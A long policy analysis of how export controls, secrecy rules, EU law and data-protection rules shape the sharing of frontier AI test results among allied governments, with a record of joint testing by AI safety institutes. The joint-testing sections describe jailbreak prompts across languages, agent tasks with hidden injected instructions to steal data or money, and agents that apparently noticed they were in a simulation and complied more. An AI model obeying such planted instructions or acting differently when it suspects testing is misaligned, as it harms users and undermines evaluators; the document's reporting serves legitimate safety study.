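In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It added entry 4E091 to the US control list, covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Companies would have needed authorisation to send these weights to many countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* also describes a new exception, AIA, for some closed weights. The rule eased exports within a list of close partners that included Belgium, Britain, Japan and South Korea but not Poland, a NATO ally with a smaller AI industry. If industrial rivalry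 among allies had shaped the list, the easiest terms should have gone to those least able to compete.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although many people then spoke of it as repealed. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, decided that the announcement was also a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect, and companies had to weigh the risk of later enforcement within a five-year limitation period.

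BIS ended that uncertainty on 19 November 2026 with a rule that formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Weights may still count as technology, but they no longer have a dedicated control. A laboratory would probably not need a licence to send them to any of the four cities unless Commerce specifically required one.

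#### Access to a hosted model

The hardest question is whether giving testers login details counts as an export. For years BIS held that using software on an American server from abroad is not an export, as long as the user cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. It gave versions of this position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under that position, all four groups of testers can use the model freely.

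The US Commerce Department took a different position on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence. The requirement covered every foreign person's access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a provision of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

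The second ground looks weak for this package. London, Brussels, Tokyo and Seoul are outside the countries the provision targets, so Commerce would have to argue that access given to testers there might leak to someone else. The statutory ground is broader, but it still concerns exports, so Commerce would have to show that answering a prompt is an export.

The government's best argument for restricting foreign access to a model may be distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. That user never receives the weights but acquires part of what makes them valuable. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) offers another argument. If a model writes instructions for a controlled cyber weapon, the answer may be "technology", and it plainly reaches the user. He calls the government's authority plausible, but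 thinks a ban on all foreign access would need the further justification that the company's filters cannot reliably block the dangerous answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, noting that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. It also compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes do this, so the possibility of distillation arguably should not count as a release either.

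The analogy is more useful to the Korean engineer in California than to a tester in Seoul, because the object-code exemption applies only to releases inside the United States. Sending object code abroad has long counted as an export. The tester in Seoul has to rely on the simpler argument that the program stays on the American server and only its answers go abroad.

The exclusion for published information covers subscriptions open to anyone, so a paying Fable customer might try to invoke it, although a subscriber gets answers and not the model. No reading of "published" covers what the government testers in this example want, which is a model that nobody else can use yet, perhaps with its safeguards lowered.

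The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. Critics of the June letter treat the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have that authority. That inference is reasonable, but legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency already claims.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The withdrawal restored access but did not settle whether Commerce could send a similar letter about the next model.

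While in force, such a letter would have blocked the login for all four cities unless Commerce granted a licence. According to Cyber Security News, the ban also covered transfers between foreign countries, so London could not have passed a copy of the model to Brussels. Routine technical support could also have been difficult, because the ban covered the laboratory's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies would also have to check for indirect routes to a restricted model, such as internal tools that send it prompts automatically. A government institute would have had to check its testing software in the same way.

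The letter did not distinguish allies with competing AI industries from other allies, or even allies from adversaries. Rivalry among allies should produce a more selective restriction. Security secrecy or a rushed decision would explain this one better, though officials could also have had a commercial motive.

BIS took a different approach to remote access in its November rule, which requires licences for advanced chips that will go into data centres supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, or in Macau. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that this narrows the older position on remote access without completely overturning it. The licence applies to the chips, not to each session on them, so the rule does not affect a British institute that logs in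 to an American model.

### Official and commercial secrecy

The export rules may allow the laboratory to send information that secrecy rules still restrict. Much depends on who holds the information, because the laboratory can share its own test scores, but a US official who received them in confidence usually cannot.

#### The classified American threshold

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told several agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps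 to choose.

The order does not require the partners to be American, so AISI or the Japanese institute could be one. But any foreign institute would come after the US government in the sequence. If the laboratory planned to launch 40 days after finishing the model and the US government used its full 30 days, AISI would have ten days for its own tests before launch. If the launch were planned for day 30, AISI would have none. A record of whether AISI had ever received access would not show this lost testing time.

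The US government's own findings are harder to obtain. The order lets agencies share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate" but does not mention allied governments. It does not forbid sharing with them either, and the United States has agreements with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU on protecting classified information. Those agreements set out how the recipient must protect the information but do not oblige anyone to share it.

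The laboratory could send British officials its own score, say 62 per cent on a hacking test, while the NSA kept secret whether that score put the model over the threshold. AISI's usual partner, CAISI, might also be the wrong American office for them to talk to, because it belongs to NIST, and the order gives NIST only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary, in designing the process.

RUSI considers the difference between this classified threshold and the EU's published legal powers more important than the fact that governments want access. If a criterion is secret, allies cannot argue with it or tell whether it treats their companies unfairly.

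The order also mixes security with commercial aims. Its opening section promises a cybersecurity effort that enhances "both our national security and our global AI dominance". But the operative sections contain no instruction to favour American companies over allied ones, and they disclaim any mandatory licensing. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) still asks how voluntary the review can be, given that Commerce later used export controls against a leading developer's latest model.

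The US Trade Secrets Act separately protects company secrets by making it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. CAISI would therefore normally need the laboratory's agreement before forwarding the package to London. The statute does not prevent the laboratory from sending the package itself. This favours direct exchange between companies and foreign institutes, and it leaves the company in control of who receives which information.

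#### What Brussels can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers that AISI lacks. Under Article 91 it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. Developers that refuse face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

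The powers apply much more clearly to a model on the European market than to the unreleased one in the package. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for such work. The Commission could ask for early access, and the laboratory might agree, but the Act gives the AI Office no clear right to it. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe, and the Commission would then lose much of its leverage.

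Europe's strongest power to demand access to a model could conflict with the June letter. If Brussels ordered an American company to provide access that, under Commerce's theory, required a US licence, the order would not replace the licence. The company would have to obtain one or break one government's rules.

#### When Brussels wants to share

Suppose the AI Office gets the scores and the flaw report and wants to send both to London. Article 78 requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and classified information. But its fifth paragraph allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities of third countries" if the exchange is necessary, accords with international and trade agreements, and is covered by a confidentiality arrangement with those authorities that guarantees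 adequate protection.

Those conditions cause a problem that has little to do with industrial rivalry. AISI, a directorate of a ministry, is not a regulator, and neither are CAISI or the Japanese and Korean institutes. A lawyer who read the conditions broadly might count a ministry with some regulatory functions as a regulatory authority, but a more cautious lawyer would send the documents to a British regulator, which may lack both the staff and the secure computers to use them.

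Even a regulator would need a confidentiality arrangement first. Article 78 permits such an arrangement, but the EU would still have to negotiate it. Negotiators could be slow because they distrust the other side's security, fear helping its companies, or have other work. Readers can't tell from the Act's wording which of these reasons explains a delay.

Authorities may be able to share warnings more easily than documents. The fourth paragraph of Article 78 preserves their rights and duties to exchange information and circulate warnings, including in cross-border cooperation, though it would be risky to read this as permission to send trade secrets to anyone. The AI Office could probably tell the UK government that a particular model has a serious flaw and that hospitals should restrict its access to their systems, while leaving out the exploit code and the developer's internal records. The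 UK government could then act on the warning in time, but it wouldn't have enough detail to confirm the flaw.

AISI can share whatever information it has if the company consents, but a statute limits further sharing of anything the AI Office compels a company to disclose. Stronger domestic powers could therefore give Europe more information without giving its allies any more.

### Personal data and localisation

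Most evaluation data contain no information about identifiable people. A hacking score is not personal data, and neither is a description of a software flaw, unless it names the researcher or a victim. Login details identify the testers, but handling them is routine. The model itself could sometimes contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because users may be able to extract some of those data. This matters more for sending a model's weights than for testing a hosted model's ability to attack a simulated network.

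The 500 conversations are harder to share because people tell chatbots their names, illnesses and employers, and records of dangerous conversations may include the most sensitive details.

#### European conversations on their way abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company in California when it offers services to people in Europe. The company needs a legal basis for using these people's conversations in safety tests and should send no more than the tests require. Separate rules apply if it sends the conversations to a recipient outside the EU, even when the data are already in California, according to guidance from the European Data Protection Board. The company therefore makes a transfer under the GDPR if it sends them from California to London, but not if it sends them to Brussels.

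The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that another country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission renewed Britain's in December 2025, until December 2031. South Korea has had one since 2021, and it covers public authorities as well as companies. The London and Seoul testers can therefore receive the conversations without a special transfer contract, as long as the laboratory meets the other requirements.

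Transfers to Tokyo are less straightforward. Japan's adequacy decision, as the Commission adopted it in 2019, covers business operators that handle personal information. Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that Japanese law places outside that category. The laboratory would probably need another legal basis, such as the EU's standard contractual clauses. That would add paperwork rather than block the transfer, but the paperwork can take weeks that a tester does not have before a launch.

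These legal differences do not closely match patterns of industrial competition. South Korea is a serious competitor in AI and chips, yet its public bodies have the easier route. Japan's difficulty arises because its privacy law once treated public bodies and businesses separately.

American law does little to stop the conversations from leaving the country. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of bulk sensitive personal data to China, Russia and a few other countries, but it does not cover any of the four destinations.

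#### The return journey to Washington

If the AI Office collected conversations of its own and wanted to send them to CAISI, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework would seem the obvious route. The Commission adopted it in July 2023, after the Court of Justice had struck down two predecessors over American surveillance. The General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, rejecting a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who then appealed to the Court of Justice.

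That litigation matters less for transatlantic exchange between government testers than people often assume. Only companies that certify their compliance and come under the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can use the framework. CAISI is a government agency and cannot sign up, so the European Commission would need another arrangement for sending it the conversations whether or not the framework survives. A ruling against the framework would still hurt indirectly, because an American laboratory may rely on it to bring European users' data to California.

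EU institutions also have their own data-protection regulation, which is very similar to the GDPR. They can transfer data under the same adequacy decisions, or under an administrative arrangement between public bodies that the EU's data-protection supervisor has approved. In exceptional cases, they can transfer data for important reasons of public interest. An urgent warning might qualify, but a regular supply of conversations for research would be much harder to justify on that basis.

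#### Non-personal data and foreign governments

Since September 2025, Article 32 of the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to guard against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign court order for such data generally needs a basis in an international agreement or, without one, must meet further conditions.

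If the AI Office stored its test logs with an American cloud company in Ireland, the Data Act would bar the company from handing them over merely because the US government asked. This rule covers compelled access through a cloud company, not voluntary exchange between testing institutes. The Data Act would therefore not prevent the AI Office from choosing to send the same logs to the US government, although Article 78 of the AI Act might.

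#### Korean localisation rules

South Korea has some of the most contested localisation rules among these allies. It requires permission to export detailed map data, citing the threat from North Korea. Its security certification for cloud services has also made it difficult for foreign companies to host many government systems, partly because the stricter levels require equipment to be in the country and physically separate from that of other customers. American trade officials call both sets of rules barriers to US companies. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, the two governments committed to facilitating the cross-border transfer of data, "including for location, reinsurance, and personal data".

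That list does not include AI test results. The map rules do not apply to a table of hacking scores. The cloud rules govern where Korean public bodies store data and do not generally forbid them to send a report abroad. They could affect the Korean institute if it wanted to keep the package on a foreign company's servers, and could complicate a joint test that required everyone to work on one American cloud platform.

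Korea's privacy law covers the conversations of Korean users and requires a recognised basis for sending personal data overseas. In September 2025 Korea recognised the EU's data protection as equivalent to its own, so the Korean institute can now send personal data to Brussels more easily. Trade agreements between allies increasingly discourage data localisation. Since July 2024, for example, the EU and Japan have barred each other from imposing a range of localisation requirements, with exceptions for legitimate public aims.

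If the Korean rules reduce safety sharing, they probably do so indirectly. Officials who have spent years arguing about maps and cloud contracts may trust each other less when they discuss AI testing. That would be a political effect, which cannot be established from the laws themselves.

### Redaction, secure rooms and tests that travel

Redaction solves more of the privacy problem than of the other legal problems. The laboratory could remove names from the 500 conversations, or send only a summary of the pattern of failure. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that data in which codes replace identities are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people. The London testers might therefore be able to treat coded conversations as anonymous, although the laboratory cannot because it holds the key.

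A record can identify a user even after her name is removed, for example if she wrote that she is the only night pharmacist in a small town. The identifying detail may also explain the model's failure. If the model gave dangerous medical advice because it misunderstood her work, deleting her profession could make the record useless to a tester.

Redacting the flaw report means leaving out the exploit code. That reduces the risk of a leak and may remove the report from the intrusion-software controls entirely, but the testers can no longer check whether the flaw can be exploited. Redaction does not help when the finding itself is the secret, such as a model's failure on a test, because it would remove the very information the company is meant to share with London.

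The effect of using a secure room depends on which law applies. If a British tester flies to California and reads controlled source code in a guarded office, the laboratory has made a deemed export to Britain, regardless of how secure the office is. If she only types prompts and reads the answers, there is no release under the traditional reading. The June letter would still have covered her, because it applied to foreign nationals on American soil.

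The laboratory could also put an encrypted copy of the model on a server in London. Under the EAR, sending unclassified technology does not count as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to certain standards and the company does not store it in certain countries. However, giving a foreign tester the means to decrypt the copy requires any authorisation that a direct release would have required.

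If an official in Tokyo logs in to view European users' conversations on a server in Brussels, EU privacy regulators regard this as a transfer to Japan, even though the file stays in Brussels. A secure room can satisfy a demand for careful handling, but the transfer still needs a legal basis.

Sending the test to the data works best. AISI could give the laboratory a set of questions and its testing software, Inspect. The laboratory could then run the test in California and return the scores. No foreign national would use the model, no conversations would leave the laboratory, and the scores would probably not count as controlled technology. This would have been possible even during the June ban, as long as American staff ran the test and the returned files contained no controlled information.

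But the British government would lose much of what it wanted from access. The laboratory would see the questions and could train a later model on them. AISI would have to trust that the laboratory had tested the right version with the right settings, and its testers could not ask follow-up questions when the model gave a strange answer. This arrangement is the most convenient legally, but it is also the closest to the one-line report that, in Crawford and Sobel's model, a receiver has reason to distrust. An independent American evaluator could supervise the run, which would help if both governments trusted the evaluator.

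### Permission and practice

Legally, most of the package can reach all four governments in some form. The largest outright obstacle in 2026 was an exceptional American order that lasted 18 days. Ordinary data-localisation laws barely restrict the sharing of test scores or information about software flaws.

The texts also leave many decisions to officials. The Commerce Department decides whether to grant a licence, American agencies decide which assessments are "appropriate" to share, and the Commission decides with whom to negotiate a confidentiality arrangement. Industrial rivalry could influence each decision without any change in the law. For example, an official could lawfully approve Canada's request in a day and leave South Korea's unanswered for a month.

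Testers who trust each other may also exchange a warning by telephone long before lawyers have agreed on the proper channel. The published rules don't include every restriction, since "is informed" letters are private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China before it sent one about an AI model. Only a record of actual exchanges can show whether the information a laboratory may legally share reached its recipient.

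## The record of joint testing by government institutes

Between November 2024 and July 2026, the Network's ten members published three joint tests and two statements of good practice. These are the fullest public record of what allied testing institutes share with one another. The three tests all appeared within nine months. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for later joint tests up to October 2026 and found none.

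| Publication | Participants | Models | What members exchanged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot test, November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore, with input from other members | Llama-3.1 405B | Test settings, code and full answers | Small differences in method moved scores by five points or more |
| Language and cyber test, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and Britain led; the other seven members had smaller roles | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Translations, a French cyber benchmark, answers and human grades | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English |
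| Agent test, July 2025 | Singapore and Britain led; seven others took part, but not the United States | Anonymous open and closed models | New tasks, simulated tools, translations and transcripts | Agents behaved safely in fewer than half of the tasks on average |
| Consensus list, February 2026 | The Network | None | Views on good practice | Eight areas of agreement; what to share remained an open question |
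| Best-practice guide, July 2026 | The Network | None | Guidance for outside testers | Covers automated tests only |

### The pilot

For several weeks in late 2024, technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly and ran the same public tests on Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. On GSM8K, a test made up of school mathematics problems, the US institute measured the model's accuracy at 96.4 per cent and Singapore's at 89.9 per cent, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples.

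To find the cause, the institutes exchanged their code and the model's complete answers, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Their testing software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the text and in how long an answer it allowed. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent.

The American and British teams got different scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, because they prompted the model differently. The Americans gave it detailed instructions and let it reason in writing first, and it scored 82.7. The British gave it only basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. Both scores were correct for the conditions each team used.

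A government that receives only a score from an ally can't tell whether it reflects the model, the instructions or a software bug. The pilot partners exchanged enough information to find out, so their sharing was very complete. But no country's industry had much to lose, because the partners were sharing facts about a public model's answers to public questions, and they accepted that two of the three tests were probably too easy to be informative.

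### Safeguards in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part of the exercise. The institutes translated about 700 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks into nine languages, including French, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model graded the answers. Human reviewers at the participating institutes then checked the grades.

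The reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Each language had a single full test run and few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

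The exercise was more informative about automated grading. The grading model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. Most often, they disagreed about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and suggested legal advice. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the details made the test easier to carry out. An institute without Japanese speakers would probably have missed many such cases, so the smaller partners could contribute even if they never ran a model.

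In a second part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large's hacking ability on a public benchmark and on one that France had developed internally, making about 130,000 attempts at the French questions. Mistral is a French company, so France was helping a foreign government measure how useful a French product could be to a hacker. Britain could have tested the model without French help because the weights were available to download, but a government intent on protecting its national champion would probably not have supplied the questions.

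The Network named both models in the language test but did not publish which one got which score. One model was French and the other came from Google. Matching scores to names would have identified either a French or an American product as less safe, which could be a commercial reason for not doing so. The Network also had other grounds, since its stated aim was to improve testing methods and a ranking based on so few runs might have been unfair. Japan and Australia repeated parts of the test themselves, so at least these two allies must have known which model was which, even though the public did not.

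### The agent test and the missing American institute

In July 2025 the members turned to testing agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* how two models handled 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group contained traps, such as a password in a list of tweets the user asked the agent to publish. The tools were simulated, so a failure could not hurt anyone.

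An agent passed if it refused a criminal task, ignored the hidden instructions or dealt safely with the trap. The larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent by language. The smaller model averaged 23 per cent. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because agents failed some harmless tasks when they could not operate their tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more willing to comply.

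Automated grading again worked badly. It disagreed with humans on 15 to 41 per cent of the tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

A separate set of cyber tests examined how testers' own choices affect results. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on simulated hacking tasks, and five members studied the transcripts. Doubling the text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the simulated computers affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed. A tester who had only the final scores would have taken those failures as evidence that the agents were weak hackers. By exchanging transcripts, the institutes gave each other something close to verifiable disclosure, which makes it difficult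 to be strategically vague.

The United States is missing from the participant lists in both full reports of the 2025 exercises. The February list is incomplete, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a summary from the time, credits the United States with "input and analysis" in the cyber strand. There is no sign of an American role in July, and Adan and colleagues also record the country as absent.

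Other official accounts are inconsistent. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* reports ten participating countries. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a joint leader of the July test, while the British account lists only Singapore and Britain as leaders. These lists show well enough who did most of the work, but a name's absence from them is weak evidence of a policy.

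The United States may have missed the July exercise because it had decided to share less, or for administrative reasons, since the Commerce Secretary had given CAISI its new instructions only in June. The other members went ahead, and the exercise was the largest the Network had run.

### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in the three exercises. Singapore and Britain ran models in all three, and Australia ran them in both 2025 tests. The United States ran them only in the pilot, and Japan only in February 2025. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office first ran them in July 2025. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs, but both contributed in other ways. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, and Canada analysed results in two languages in February.

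The division of labour differs from what we would expect if industrial rivalry had shaped it. France and South Korea both want national AI industries that can compete with the leaders, yet their part in the testing grew. Kenya is not a commercial threat to the other countries, but it worked on results that other institutes had produced. Adan and colleagues see a problem of control, because the institutes that own the testing platforms also set the rules. They add that we cannot tell from the documents whether Canada or Kenya wanted a different role.

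Money and staff probably explain some of this. Canada is now spending $50 million to expand its institute, according to *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a page from its innovation ministry, ISED. But Australia ran models in 2025 before it had an institute. It used researchers from its national science agency, a university and several small organisations, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A member without a large testing staff could therefore take part fully with outside help.

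There was also a technical reason to let one institute run most of the tests. After the trouble in the pilot, the members wanted everyone to use the same settings, which is easier with a single operator. But fewer people can then catch a mistake. The pilot partners noticed Singapore's low mathematics score only because two other institutes had run the same test. In discussing information sharing, Thurnherr warned that institutes that avoid all duplication can end up with a research "monoculture" in which nobody checks the shared method. The repeat runs by Japan and Australia in February 2025 gave some protection against this.

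### The new name and American interests

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that its mandate also changed. The United States launched the Network in 2024 with the stated purpose of building a scientific basis for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation", according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*. The members now describe their subject as the science of evaluation. Britain became Network Coordinator, responsible in 2026 for turning the discussions into detailed guidance.

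The narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting five months after the test in which it had no recorded part. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published in February, CAISI promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. It listed promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence among its aims there.

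CAISI's commercial interests favour sharing test methods, though its wider commercial mandate makes it reasonable to worry that it will hold other information back. If foreign institutes test models in the American way, American companies face fewer unfamiliar demands when they sell abroad. Thurnherr made a similar argument for sharing standards, which spares domestic developers from satisfying different expectations in each country. According to NIST, the Network members' preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The Network's July 2026 guide then built on that draft.

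Competition for industry can therefore encourage a government to give its methods away. Britain and Singapore also have reason to want other institutes to use their testing software, Inspect and Moonshot. Allies may exchange methods freely even when industrial rivalry is strong, which weakens the common reassurance that such exchanges within the Network show rivalry isn't undermining cooperation.

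### What the members agreed to share

The February 2026 consensus list in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* covers eight points that few testers would dispute, such as setting a clear objective, reporting uncertainty and making results repeatable. The paper also lists questions that the members had not settled, including what information evaluators should share.

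*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, largely avoids that question because it covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, and how to build a new test. Governments worried about weapons or cyberattacks need help with all of these. The network's members said they chose this scope because new testing organisations will probably start with automated tests. They plan to work on agents next.

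In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute proposes selective disclosure, in which what evaluators share depends on the audience. Under suitable controls, trusted governments could receive sensitive details withheld from the public, and developers could receive the full findings so that they can fix the flaws. The institute suggests that an evaluator who finds a successful jailbreak could send the method securely to the developer or to government bodies such as the Network's members.

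This would make the Network a protected channel like the one Carnegie and Carson describe. But the Canadian post is a proposal and gives no example of such a transfer. It also does not discuss how a company would react if ten governments learned of its worst flaw, some of which have competing companies to promote.

### Testing by Britain and the United States

The United States and Britain, the two countries with the strongest testing records, have taken joint testing further than the full Network has. In November 2024 their institutes released results from tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conducted before Anthropic launched it that October. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of the model's biological, cyber and software skills and of its safety. They published a similar joint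 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December.

In these cases, the developer gave both institutes access to the model, and each ran its own tests before comparing results with the other, so neither government had to hand over a model. This avoids some of the risk of passing company secrets between states, but it depends on the developer granting access to both institutes.

The institutes' later published work is more varied. In 2025 both helped OpenAI look for weaknesses, with CAISI concentrating on the security of its agent and AISI on safeguards against biological misuse. They worked in parallel, and this does not show how much they told each other. They collaborated more closely on a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. They completed it after Washington had suspended a wider technology deal with Britain, so a commercial dispute had not stopped the testers from working together. But Kimi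 K3 was a Chinese model that was already public, and two months later Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test.

The early tests fit Thurnherr's exception for trusted allies better than they fit the rivalry explanation. Britain has one of the larger AI industries among America's allies, so a government guarding its market should have been more careful with Britain than with Kenya or Australia. But Britain is also an unusually close intelligence partner and has more experienced testers, and those advantages could have outweighed a real commercial worry.

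### Methods, results and models

In this record, allies rarely share results or models, and they share methods only selectively. The members have shared public benchmarks, software, translations and grading guides, and France contributed an internal cyber test. They have published no joint test of biological or chemical risks, most likely for security reasons, even though the February 2025 summary named both as areas where international work was important.

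The summary is too harsh about how members shared results. During the exercises, they exchanged whole transcripts and corrected each other's errors. They published the scores but often did not name the models.

The claim about models is better supported. The models in the first two exercises had downloadable weights, so no institute needed a partner's help to get them. At least one model in the July 2025 exercise was closed, but the published accounts omit how the testers obtained it and whether it was already on sale. There is no record of a Network exercise that tested an unreleased model.

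Most of the evidence fits the simpler description that members have shared what they could without asking a company or a security agency for permission. Company confidentiality and security secrecy would both produce that pattern. Industrial rivalry could too, but the joint tests did little to show whether it limits sharing, because no member had to give another an unreleased product or a damaging secret about its own industry. France came closest to doing so when it helped test Mistral Large.

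The public record also misses private exchanges. Australia and Canada have an agreement to exchange information on AI risks, methods, tools and evaluations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* records that Canada signed a $1 million partnership on alignment research with AISI in July 2025. Under arrangements like these, an institute could send a warning or refuse a request without any outsider knowing. Adan and colleagues use "none recorded" to mean that a role was not reported. Similarly, the lack of a public record of an exchange within the Network does not show that none took place.

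The lack of a published joint test in the 15 months after July 2025 is therefore hard to interpret. Members may have lost interest, moved sensitive work out of public view, or spent their time on the guide. American reluctance alone is a poor explanation, because the other nine members completed their largest exercise without the United States, and the published tests stopped while CAISI was hosting meetings again.

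## Who was given access to the strongest models in 2026

The disputes of 2026 are better evidence than the Network's joint tests, which reveal little about how governments and companies treat a product they would rather keep to themselves. Most of the disputes concerned Mythos, a family of Anthropic models that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Journalists got much of this story from anonymous officials, which matters most for claims about motive.

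### April and May: Britain tests and the EU asks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected partners, because it thought the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. The partner programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. AISI also tested the model and published its findings within about a week of the announcement. According to TNW, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

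EU officials had much less access. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico spoke to, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic. The BSI learned something from those talks about how Claude Mythos worked but could not test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. ENISA declined to comment on its contacts. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice, but the Commission did not answer when Politico asked whether the office had access to Mythos.

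The Decoder's explanation is that the EU had no body able to deal with Anthropic on the same technical level. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had already tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in all, but it had struggled to fill senior posts, and its rigid pay scales deterred candidates from private companies. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the AI Act, gave Politico a legal reason: Anthropic had not put Mythos on the European market, so the Act gave Brussels little power over it.

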